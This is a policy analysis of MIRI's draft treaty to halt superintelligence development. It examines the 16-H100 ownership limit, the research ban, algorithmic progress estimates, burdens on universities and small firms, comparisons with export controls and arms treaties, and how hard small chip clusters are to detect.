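Most of these estimates use data from before AI systems did much AI research. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data from Anthropic. Lorica (2026) summarises the work in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed the performance of released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast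 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, the comparison period given by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI.

If progress in methods has doubled in pace, the yearly factor is squared, so threefold a year becomes ninefold and tenfold becomes a hundredfold. At ninefold, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below two within a year. The true factor could be higher, because METR's figure covers all improvement, including any from larger training runs. If the overall pace doubled but gains from larger runs did not speed up, the pace of gains from better methods must have more than doubled.

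There are good reasons not to write a hundredfold improvement into a treaty. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A speed-up of 1.4 would raise algorithmic progress from threefold a year to only about 4.7-fold. Much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Someone with 16 chips also cannot use Anthropic's unpublished methods until they leak or somebody else rediscovers them. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. For an agreement that might begin in 2027 or 2028, assuming only threefold progress a year looks optimistic.

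### Progress before, under and outside an agreement

An agreement cannot undo progress made before it starts. MIRI expected its thresholds to take effect after one to two years. In that time, methods would improve three- to ninefold at the slower rate and ten- to a hundredfold at the faster one. The fivefold gap between the training limit and gpt-oss-120b would close in about 18 months at the slower rate and eight months at the faster one. Thirteen months have now passed, so if the faster rate is right, a developer could already train an equally capable model within the limit.

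Algorithmic progress is at least visible, so shortly before signing, negotiators could test what a run of 10²⁴ operations produces and set the limits accordingly. They could not erase the knowledge afterwards, and Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

Hidden research after an agreement starts is harder to allow for. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice any effort that involves many researchers and chips. They concede that a small effort, such as work on a different approach to machine intelligence, might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. If an owner of 16 chips can also run an open-weight model that does useful AI research, they would need even fewer people.

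In a separate post on states that never join the agreement, MIRI accepts that their research could reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, and in the extreme case could cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing power. It expects this to take a state with few chips many years. The coalition would refuse to sell such states chips or chipmaking equipment, and their existing hardware would gradually wear out. But few people can advance frontier AI research, so even a few emigrants could make a large difference. Members would therefore forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, discourage travel by people with sensitive knowledge, and pay for former AI developers to work on something safer.

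The post pays less attention to how research done outside the coalition could be used inside it. If a laboratory outside the coalition published a method that cut the computation needed by nine-tenths, anyone inside with 16 chips could use it, and the coalition's lead in hardware would not prevent this. Members could ban the paper but would have trouble keeping it off the internet.

### A research ban and a list of approved methods

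MIRI mainly proposes to stop this progress. The draft would restrict research into four things: methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training across scattered sites or evading the thresholds, better AI chip designs, and better ways of making the chips. An international division would classify restricted work as either banned or controlled, and governments would allow controlled work but monitor it. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or finding new materials, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

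Besides steady improvement, Scher and colleagues worry that an advance like the transformer could arrive with little warning and leave the coalition no time to adjust. A different approach to AI might also need far fewer chips than current methods.

To enforce the ban, the United States and China would interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in selected organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That seems few enough to watch, but the wider population is too large, since about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions or tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge.

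The draft would also require any training run above 10²² operations to use only methods from an approved list, and inspectors would check the code before the run began. According to MIRI, the list would probably contain algorithms that existed before the agreement. A new method in a declared run would then be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Inspectors would also learn how much a given amount of computation could achieve, which would help them judge whether the thresholds were still low enough.

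The list does not apply to runs below 10²² operations, which need no approval and which 16 H100s can finish within a week. Inventing a better method might be illegal, but the list would not stop a small owner from using one in a run of this size.

The faster algorithms improve, the more this gap matters. Methods would have to become 100 times more efficient for 10²² operations to achieve what 10²⁴ did when the agreement began. That would take 4.2 years if efficiency rose threefold a year, and two years if it rose tenfold a year. An exempt owner could then spend a week training a model as capable as the best that the agreement had originally allowed under supervision, without having to tell anyone. Applying the list to smaller runs would change little, because nobody could check them. The list is useful in monitored data centres, but the agreement relies on the ban to keep better methods from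 owners of 16 chips.

Exempt chips are also enough for the experiments behind new methods. Each of the largest runs that Gundlach and colleagues used to compare transformers with LSTMs would take about a minute on 16 H100s. The transformer's advantage was visible at that scale, and although some important discoveries are not, a limit near 16 chips would not prevent someone from making another discovery like this one.

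Data is another weak point. The draft defines the methods used to create frontier models to include selecting and generating data, so the ban would presumably cover work to improve data. But a person can ask an existing model to write a million worked examples without appearing to do research. If data drives most progress, regulators would have to decide which uses of a legal model count as restricted work, and then detect them.

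### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues call a research ban controversial and "normally a bad idea". Their claim, which they say is mainly descriptive, is that preventing superintelligence requires stopping the work that leads to it, because AI would otherwise keep improving even with a fixed amount of computation.

A ban might conflict with freedom of speech. American law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped its case against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979 before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues also cite biologists' 1975 agreement to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Those biologists acted voluntarily and shared a concern about the risks of their work, but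 many AI researchers do not share the concern about AI.

The ban's scope would also be hard to define. A better training method for a medical model may work equally well for a general one, so regulators could not always tell from a project's stated purpose whether to permit it. Tracking researchers is also open to political abuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a handful of people in control of a superintelligence would be a much greater threat to freedom.

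Automation may be the more serious practical problem. Barnett writes that restricting human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. METR's findings suggest that they already do so to some extent, at least inside a company with enormous computing resources. Interviews and employment records would reveal little about a program that ran experiments on its own.

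If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the ban may be less necessary than its supporters think, because the cap on training would already prevent much of the progress. Their argument would be stronger if it rested on larger experiments and accounted for improvements in training data.

Scher and colleagues reply that if research continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong even if they could. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a limit that started at 16 chips would have to fall to the level of a typical home computer, a tenth to a third of an H100, in about three and a half to four and a half years. At tenfold a year, it would take about two years. Even at 1.6-fold, it would take only eight to eleven years, and Scher and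 colleagues think the halt may have to last for decades. Someone who wants a long halt without a research ban therefore has to explain who would inspect people's computers. This argument is weaker against someone who wants only a short pause, or who doubts that small machines could ever train anything dangerous.

### Ways to respond

Unlike adjustments to the limits and every other measure, which gain a fixed amount of time and then have to be repeated, a research ban slows the rate at which algorithms improve. To make the 500-fold gap between the training limit and the largest runs of 2025 last 20 years, a ban would have to hold improvement to about 36% a year. That is demanding, but it leaves room for some cheating. A ban that only halved the pace would make the gap last twice as long, or about 11 years if algorithms would otherwise improve threefold a year and about five if they would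 improve tenfold.

An agreement meant to last only a few years might not need a ban on research. If methods became three times as efficient each year, they would be 243 times as efficient after five years, and a run of 10²⁴ operations would still fall short of the largest runs of 2025. But methods would also improve before the agreement started, and a single year's delay would close the remaining gap. At tenfold a year, five years would make methods 100,000 times as efficient, and the training limit would no longer restrain anyone. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. A short agreement without such limits would also end badly, because companies could apply several years of improvements to their full stock of chips on the day it expired. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of around five years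 might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that it would be long enough to make superintelligence safe.

Negotiators could instead start with a wider margin. A training limit of 10²³ operations, a tenth of the draft's, would gain 2.1 years if algorithms become three times more efficient each year, or one year if they become ten times more efficient. To keep the same two-year delay for a banned run, the holdings limit would have to be 1.6 H100s. This would let inspectors search for small sets of chips once, at the start, instead of returning every year to look for smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that required 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would have required only about 1,000 two years later. It concludes that monitoring has to expand over time or begin large.

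Lowering the limit later would spare small owners at first and let regulators respond to observed progress. But small reductions achieve little. The cut to eight H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues have in mind would offset less than eight months of progress if algorithms improve threefold a year, and less than four months if they improve tenfold. A cut to one H100 would offset two and a half years of progress at the threefold rate. Each cut would also put some people who had bought their hardware legally over the limit. After three years of threefold annual progress, a limit lowered to keep pace would be 0.6 of an H100, and anyone with two of Nvidia's top gaming cards in one computer would exceed it.

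## Sparing universities, small firms and hobbyists

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100-equivalents partly to avoid affecting ordinary people. They write that "very few individuals" own more than 16 H100s, and the notes to the sample treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website repeat the claim. The only evidence for it in either text is the price of 16 H100s, about $500,000 in mid-2025.

### Who would be over the limit

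The claim is easy to believe for H100s. At that price, each chip cost about $31,000. An H100 also draws 700 watts, so 16 of them need more than 11 kilowatts before cooling, far more than a home normally uses.

Gaming cards are a much cheaper way to reach the limit, if they count as AI chips. It takes 38 of Nvidia's RTX 5090 cards to exceed 16 H100-equivalents. At the 2025 launch price of $1,999 each, they would cost about $76,000, less than a sixth of MIRI's figure. Hardly anyone needs that many cards for games, so the most likely private owners are people who used them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which stopped being possible in 2022. A former miner with 54 RTX 3090s would exceed the memory limit that MIRI added in 2026. Buyers of the small desktop AI computer that Nvidia launched in 2025, at $3,999, are not at risk of exceeding the limit, since each machine has about an eighth of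 the speed of an H100.

The claim covers only individuals, and many organisations own more. Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 H100s in 2024, and Stanford University's Marlowe cluster has 248. Both serve many research groups. A single group is more likely to own a server or two, which puts it close to the limit, and one new eight-chip B200 server exceeds it. Start-ups are harder to classify because many rent their computing. A company that rents has no chips to register, though the rules on training would still apply to it.

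The table shows what four possible limits would allow. The costs use the mid-2025 price, and the last column is a judgement based on these examples.

| Limit in H100-equivalents | Cost of that many H100s | Complete B200 servers allowed | RTX 5090 cards allowed | Owners likely to be over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $250,000 | 0 | 18 | A research group with two H100 servers |
| 16 | $500,000 | 0 | 37 | A research group with three H100 servers, or a small firm with one B200 server |
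| 64 | $2 million | 3 | 151 | Universities with a central AI cluster |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 55 | 2,362 | Cloud companies, large AI developers, national computing centres |

The choice between a limit of eight and a limit of 16 makes no difference to anyone buying a new B200 server, because a single one exceeds both. It does matter to people with older equipment. A group with two H100 servers could keep both under a limit of 16 but only one under a limit of eight.

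The number of additional owners a lower limit would affect is hard to estimate. When Scher and colleagues estimate how quickly inspectors could register the world's chips, they assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, with many small clusters and a few enormous ones. The number of clusters above a given size x is then proportional to x⁻ᵃ, where a higher a means relatively more small clusters. As an illustration, if a is 1, there are about 62 times as many clusters above 16 chips as above 1,000, and raising the limit from 16 to 64 would spare three quarters of the affected owners. If a is 0.5, there are only about eight times as many, and the same change would spare half. Scher and colleagues fitted their curve to data on AI supercomputers, which are a poor guide to how many departments have three servers.

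### Old chips and new ones

The exemption seems to apply mainly to chips that people already have, which makes it less generous than a limit of 16 would otherwise be. New chips would go straight from the factory into declared facilities. A hobbyist with four H100s could keep them, but it is hard to see how she could legally replace them when they wore out after a few years. The exemption could therefore become useless long before the agreement ended.

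The draft is not entirely consistent about whether private sales would be possible. It would require governments to monitor AI chip sales for signs of someone assembling a new cluster, which would be unnecessary if private sales were impossible. Perhaps Scher and colleagues had the second-hand market in mind. Sales within member countries would have a presumption of approval, but the rule requiring 14 days' notice covers "any planned transfer of AI chips" and sets no minimum. On a literal reading, a student selling one used chip to another student would need the Coalition Technical Body's permission. The commentary on monitoring sales covers only sales above one H100-equivalent, and a final text could apply the same minimum to the notice rule.

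The fear of a ban on gaming hardware has some basis, because the draft's definition of AI chips names GPUs and makes no exception for the ones sold to gamers. If the definition does cover gaming cards, every new one would have to go to a monitored data centre, and shops could not sell any. MIRI answers that nobody would cross the limit by owning a few old consoles, which is true but only concerns how many chips a person may keep.

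Scher and colleagues almost certainly don't intend this. They expect monitoring of chip factories to have little effect on other products, such as smartphone chips. But gamers can reasonably object to the wording until someone writes the annex that will define AI chips.

### What an owner over the limit would face

Article V of the draft, on consolidating chips, sets one rule for all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, but an appendix on carrying it out treats large and small owners differently. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where it was if inspectors could secure and monitor it. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move to shared facilities, with the moves under way by day 100, although the commentary on Article V says only that moving small clusters "may be necessary". Neither the appendix nor the commentary specifies what happens to clusters between 1,000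 and 10,000.

Princeton and Stanford would therefore have to move their clusters out of their current buildings, unless those buildings became shared facilities. The universities would still own the chips and would use them over the internet. The new site would need to be quick for inspectors to reach, for example within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. If there were still too many sites to monitor, the Coalition Technical Body could require governments to consolidate further.

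Governments would also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers so they could more easily check what the chips were doing. This would be awkward for a university whose AI chips are part of a general scientific computing cluster. Scher and colleagues concede that the separation is not strictly necessary and might cause more trouble than it saves.

The appendix lists ways to compensate owners. Governments could buy the chips outright, or let owners keep control of them in a monitored facility and offer inducements such as subsidised electricity. The article that requires consolidation doesn't entitle owners to any compensation. The Takings Clause might not protect American owners either, since a court might not treat a compulsory move as a taking if the owner kept title and remote access. It is also unclear how a government would set a fair price for chips once it had restricted who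 could buy them.

### Uses that stay free and uses that could get exemptions

Training below 10²² FLOP and running existing models would need no permission, whether the chips were in a monitored facility or at home. Above 10²² FLOP, the developer's government would have to submit all the training code and give the Body's staff supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. Staff would agree in advance on small changes that the developer could make during training, and they could ask for copies of the partly trained model or order a pause. MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP implies that these requirements would apply to runs costing as little as about $10,000, which is less than many academic conferences cost.

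The draft would let the Body make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception could allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or give smaller runs a presumption of approval. But the exceptions apply to training runs, not hardware, so a hospital with permission to train a large diagnostic model would still have to register its chips, and probably move them.

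### A university laboratory with 24 H100s

Suppose a university laboratory has three eight-chip H100 servers in one room. The servers would have cost about $750,000 in mid-2025, and their 24 chips put the laboratory eight over the limit. Its government would register the servers and move them to a shared facility, and the students would log in remotely.

Remote access would change little for most university work, because students who use a central university cluster already work remotely. Moving large datasets would take longer, since sending ten terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours. Groups that need chips beside their equipment, such as those that control robots with a large model, would face more disruption.

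Most of the laboratory's training would still need no approval. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²¹ operations. At the MIRI draft's settings, the 24 chips would finish in less than three days. They would reach 10²² operations in just under five days, so the laboratory would need inspectors only if it used all its chips on one run for longer than that. With 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, which may be more realistic for students, reaching 10²² operations would take 16 days.

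The laboratory might prefer to give up one server and keep the other two in the building. Sixteen H100s are exactly at the limit, so they could stay. However, the rule against splitting a covered cluster forbids reassigning chips so that the remainder falls below the limit, and it has no exception for an owner who sends the surplus to a monitored facility. It should have one, because the rule is meant to stop people from hiding chips, and inspectors would know where all 24 were.

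How much the draft would restrict a university laboratory may depend more on its field than on its hardware. If its students study how to train general-purpose models with less computation, the draft would restrict their work even if they owned only one chip. A laboratory that applies existing methods to protein structures would have to move its servers but could continue its research.

### A small firm with confidential data

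A firm with ten employees writes software that helps radiologists read scans. It owns one eight-chip B200 server, and its contracts with hospitals forbid it from taking patient records off its premises. The server counts as 18.2 H100-equivalents, so the firm exceeds the limit by about one chip.

The firm could not rely on the exception for medical technology, because it applies to training runs. The draft also allows less intrusive inspection at sensitive sites, but sensitivity depends on national security, and the examples are intelligence agencies and militaries, so patient records would probably not qualify. Inspectors also could not leave the server in place and prevent training by fitting slower network cables, because the fast connections are inside the machine.

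The firm probably needs less hardware, though. It could run gpt-oss-120b on a single H100, and ten H100s have enough memory for a compressed open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model to a billion tokens of medical text takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a twentieth of the reporting level. The firm would not have to show anyone its data until it trained on about 24 billion tokens, far more text than most small companies have. If it replaced the B200 server with two older H100 servers before the agreement took effect, it could do nearly all of this work privately.

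The case is a good argument against lowering the limit to eight H100s, which don't have enough memory for the 1.6-trillion-parameter models. The lower limit would help if the aim is to keep powerful models off unmonitored hardware, but the firm would have to use a weaker model or send patient records to someone else's servers.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The draft also protects confidential data. Inspectors could not remove storage devices or data from a training facility, the Body would log access to the data, and staff would have to guard against copying. Scher and colleagues mention health information, trade secrets and banking data. They also want verification methods to reveal no more than inspectors need.

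Other parts of the draft work against these protections. The Body would have to give the United States and China all the information it received or generated, including copies of models it requested from developers, and could not "filter or withhold" any of it. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so a copy of a model trained on confidential records could reveal some of them. Inspectors might also rerun a declared job to check that the owner had described it honestly, which would require the original data.

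A European drug company might accept an international inspector but object to sharing its models with two foreign governments whose companies compete with it. Scher and colleagues included the sharing rule because neither Washington nor Beijing would trust a body that could keep information from it. That is a good reason to share evidence of violations, but a weaker one to share a small company's model when inspectors have found nothing wrong.

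### Cost and dependence on large providers

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry. They cite two precedents for continuous inspection of private businesses: American nuclear power plants, which each have two resident government inspectors, and slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without inspectors on site. Those precedents suit large data centres, but nobody could afford a resident inspector for every laboratory with three servers. Such laboratories would have to move their servers to sites that have inspectors.

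Requiring only small owners to move their chips would favour the largest companies. A firm with 20,000 chips would keep its data centre, while a university with 300 would have to house them in someone else's, perhaps one run by a cloud company that competes with it for researchers. The university would depend on its host for power and repairs, and would have little bargaining power over fees because it could not take its chips back. Scher and colleagues reply that remote access is already common in cloud computing, but today's cloud users chose it and can leave. Governments could reduce the problem by letting universities or public agencies run shared facilities, which the draft would permit, or by capping what hosts may charge.

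Raising the limit to 64 H100-equivalents would also let most single laboratories keep their machines, but an unmonitored owner could then complete a banned run in six months instead of two years.

### State control over computing

Monitored chips might include a remote off switch for the Executive Council to use if it could not verify compliance. Critics could reasonably see this as a dangerous power for any government. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse centralised chips and monitoring. They suggest safeguards such as multilateral control, narrow legal authority and transparency, and point out that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance and restricts sensitive technologies.

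The Council could act only by consensus, which offers some protection because neither the United States nor China could use it to shut down a laboratory without the other's agreement. A university in Brazil or India would have less protection, since its government would not initially have a seat.

Scher and colleagues reply, as they do about tracking researchers, that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than the agreement would, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. Anyone who expects superintelligence soon should find this persuasive. Someone who doubts that it is coming would see the agreement as creating power over computing to prevent a threat they consider imaginary, and would need to find the safeguards convincing on their own merits. Precedents for surveillance are unlikely to persuade this reader, who may object to those too.

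### Where American export rules put the small user

American export controls have used much higher thresholds. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. An exception for small users would have allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That equals about 1,698 H100s, or 106 times the MIRI draft's limit.

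The exception was made because such quantities posed no significant risk to national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that training the most advanced models requires large clusters and that controls should not unduly burden beneficial uses. With 1,698 H100s, a recipient could perform 10²⁴ operations in a week but would need more than nine years to match the largest training runs of 2025. The allowance was annual, however, so a recipient could have accumulated more than 5,000 H100s in three years.

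The exception was never tested in practice, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

The regulation that rescinded it also introduced a new threshold. Until then, export controls had generally not covered remote access to chips, under a 2009 government interpretation, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, or from other places on the control list, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 758 H100-equivalents, or 42 B200 servers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting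 GPU Remote Access* (2026), the total covers one data centre or several linked ones, and sites count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the control by citing the amount of computing needed to train or run advanced models. At the MIRI draft's settings, 758 H100s would need 21 years to match the largest runs of 2025, but only 15 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. The American threshold therefore makes sense for trying to slow a rival at the frontier, but it would be useless for enforcing MIRI's training limit.

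The 2026 rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shops and social networks, because they don't pose the same threat. The MIRI draft does not exempt hardware based on its use. Such an exemption would help an animation studio with 40 gaming cards, but someone would have to check that the studio was really making films, and a size limit is meant to spare small owners that kind of inspection.

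### Small quantities in nuclear and chemical treaties

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Under its standard safeguards agreement, a government can ask the agency to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and up to ten tonnes of natural uranium. Tiny amounts in measuring instruments can also be exempt. The agency treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, which is about eight times the exemption limit.

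The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a laboratory make less than 100 grams a year of the most strictly controlled chemicals without declaring it, provided they are for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. These chemicals include nerve agents and others with few peaceful uses. The exemption does not cover work on defences against chemical weapons. A hundred grams of nerve agent could still kill many people, but it is far too little for the battlefield use that the treaty was mainly written to prevent.

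| Rule | What the small user may have | Who the limit applies to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 H100-equivalents | Each set of chips | Banned runs take too long, few individuals own more, and smaller sets are hard to find |
| AI Diffusion Rule, rescinded | About 1,698 H100-equivalents a year | Each foreign recipient | No significant risk to national security |
| American remote-access rule, 2026 | About 758 H100-equivalents | A data centre or linked group serving companies from listed places | Too little computing to count as significant for advanced models |
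| Nuclear safeguards | One kilogram of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | A whole country | Well below the amount needed for a bomb |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Less than 100 grams a year of the most restricted chemicals | Each laboratory | Research, medical or pharmaceutical use in small amounts |

Both treaties also have a national ceiling, which the MIRI draft lacks. The nuclear exemption applies to a country's total, so a government cannot obtain a bomb's worth of exempt plutonium by dividing it among eight laboratories. The chemical treaty limits each country to one tonne of the most restricted chemicals for all permitted purposes. Since 16 H100s can complete a banned training run in two years, a national exemption set at an eighth of that number, as in the nuclear case, would cover only two H100s for a whole country.

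A ceiling that low would be unreasonable for chips, which have many more everyday uses than plutonium. A ceiling of several thousand exempt chips per country might work, but governments would have to know how many there were. The nuclear exemption works because governments account for their material before they ask to have some of it exempted. The equivalent for chips would be a short registration form for small owners, with no inspections and no obligation to move their chips. The form would be a modest burden for a laboratory, but hobbyists might object more, because it would put them on a government list when Scher and colleagues meant to leave them alone.

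## Enforcing the limit and changing it over time

Registering small holdings only helps if inspectors can find the owners who don't register. How hard that is depends mostly on how many chips they have. A site with 100,000 H100s is a conspicuous industrial building, while 24 H100s are three servers that fit in a back room. A higher limit is therefore easier to enforce, but it also allows more training on unmonitored chips. MIRI's figure of 16 puts caution about training well ahead of ease of enforcement.

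### What inspectors can find

Scher and colleagues estimate roughly how hard it is to find chip sites of different sizes. Sites of 100,000 chips are easy to find because of their size and power draw, and many are already public knowledge. Intelligence services can probably locate sites of around 10,000 chips, but it is unclear whether they can locate sites of 1,000, and finding sites below 100 may be quite difficult. Scher and colleagues call a limit of 16 chips "likely to be challenging". In its post on the thresholds, MIRI goes further and admits that this limit probably can't be monitored reliably.

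Smaller chip holdings are harder to detect from their electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and that this is probably too little to reveal a site. About 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and more than 80% of the power that data centres use goes to uses other than AI. At the same rate per chip, 16 H100s would draw about as much power as 18 homes.

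The table sets this out by size. The times use the MIRI draft's settings, and the power figures are scaled from the estimate for 5,000 chips. The last column lists methods that Scher and colleagues rate as very useful to a country's own authorities.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Power | Difficulty of finding the set | Very useful methods, besides mandatory reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
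| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 120 MW | Easy | Satellites, sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 MW | Probably fairly easy | Satellites, sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1.2 MW | Unclear | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | 117 days | 120 kW | Quite difficult below this size | Interviews, inspections, undercover police work, black-market monitoring, payments to owners |
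| 16 | 2 years | 19 kW | "Likely to be challenging" | Undercover police work, black-market monitoring, payments to owners |

As the sets of chips get smaller, enforcement relies less on arms control methods and more on ordinary police work. The last row doesn't include inspections, presumably because inspectors would first have to know where to look.

Two other surveys of verification do not solve this problem. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* but do not say how small a site any of them could detect. They warn that energy measurements may catch only large-scale violations, and suggest that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. Inspectors inside a building could count even a few chips, but the host government would have to let them in.

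*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) doesn't give a minimum either. It covers thousands of chips, already more than a hundred times the MIRI limit, and adds that hundreds of thousands might be a more practical place to start. Checking smaller amounts would take more precise methods and could mean intruding on weaker clusters and even consumer hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think only two of their six approaches might work for small-scale use of advanced models: security features built into the chips, and devices that read the traffic between chips. Both need a lot more research.

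The gap is likely to widen. The number of operations chips perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If that continued for two years, 10,000 H100-equivalents of new hardware would draw less than 5 megawatts, which is below the level already described in the paper as too faint to notice. Better algorithms would also require a lower limit. The MIRI draft restricts research into more efficient chips partly because such chips make data centres harder to find.

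### The draft's procedure and what it does for small sets

Governments must file a list of clusters within 120 days, and for small clusters that list depends almost entirely on owners coming forward. Most owners probably would, since universities and companies don't usually want to break the law over a few servers. Registration also makes enforcement simpler, because an unregistered set of 24 H100s is a violation whatever its owner was computing. But the draft allows two years for finding the smallest clusters, so a list filed honestly on day 120 could still be incomplete, and the government that filed it would already be in breach.

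The register is updated every 90 days and includes serial numbers, so inspectors can compare each list with the previous one and ask about any chip that has disappeared. This doesn't help them find a set of chips that was never registered, but it makes it harder for the number of such sets to grow.

The 14 days' notice of transfers gives inspectors a chance to watch each move, and the Coalition Technical Body can demand records of everyone who has had custody of the chips. Like the updates, these measures mainly protect against chips being diverted from large registered sites to small unregistered ones.

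The duty to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent is the only routine step aimed at unregistered chips, and it is also the vaguest. It exempts a sale of one H100 but covers a sale of three of Nvidia's top gaming cards, if those count as AI chips. Scher and colleagues hope that whistleblowers will report new clusters it misses.

The draft provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. A government with credible information about a suspected site can request one, and if the Executive Council agrees, the host country has 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and check people and vehicles leaving it. The host country and the requesting country must both approve the inspection team.

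Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed a similar number, 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Wasil and colleagues. But missiles and bombers are kept at a limited number of known bases. If foreign governments had doubts about 1,000 server rooms in one country, inspecting them all at 20 a year would take 50 years. A country would be foolish to use an inspection on a suspected set of 24 chips, so in practice domestic authorities would have to find such sets.

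A more basic weakness of the inspections is that the Council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty the council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to. Still, Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume that a country that refuses to cooperate is violating the agreement, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

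Governments would have to protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations, along with their families. Non-disclosure agreements could not stop them from reporting, the Body would take anonymous reports, and member countries would offer asylum. The nuclear safeguards system has no explicit protection for whistleblowers.

These protections work best where many people know about the activity. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but perhaps only two or three people know what is in a room with three servers. Paying whistleblowers might help. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and awarded $83 million in a case against Merrill Lynch. Scher and colleagues left payments out of the draft because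 other countries might see them as bribes to betray one's own government. That worry is fair for state secrets, but it hardly applies to a technician who tells the local police about an employer's unregistered servers.

Paying the owners may work even better. Governments could buy small sets of chips outright. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests tax incentives for universities and start-ups that move their chips into large data centres, or public computing cheap enough that they don't need to own any. At mid-2025 prices, a thousand sets of 50 H100s would cost about $1.6 billion. A large government could afford this, and buying the chips would be much easier than searching a thousand buildings.

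### Lowering the line in stages

Governments could begin with the sites they can find instead of imposing a limit of 16 from the start. In an example from Scher and colleagues, owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have ten days to declare them and bring them under monitoring. Owners of more than 10,000 would have the next 30 days to do the same, and the threshold would keep falling after that.

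Lowering the limit in stages would keep the rule close to what inspectors can check, because they could improve their methods on large sites before starting on small ones. Most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few places, so the first stages would cover most of the computing power while affecting very few owners. Owners of small holdings, such as a laboratory with three servers, would have time to make other arrangements.

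Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger that states would have more opportunity to set up secret data centres. A big cluster can do a lot of computation even in a short stage. During the 30 days before the limit fell to 10,000, a site with just under 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly half as many as the largest training runs known in 2025. The timetable in the draft's appendix is safer because it starts at 10,000 on the first day, but its final stage is long. A set of just under 100 chips could complete five banned runs between day 100, when monitoring extends to sets of more than 100, and the end of the second year.

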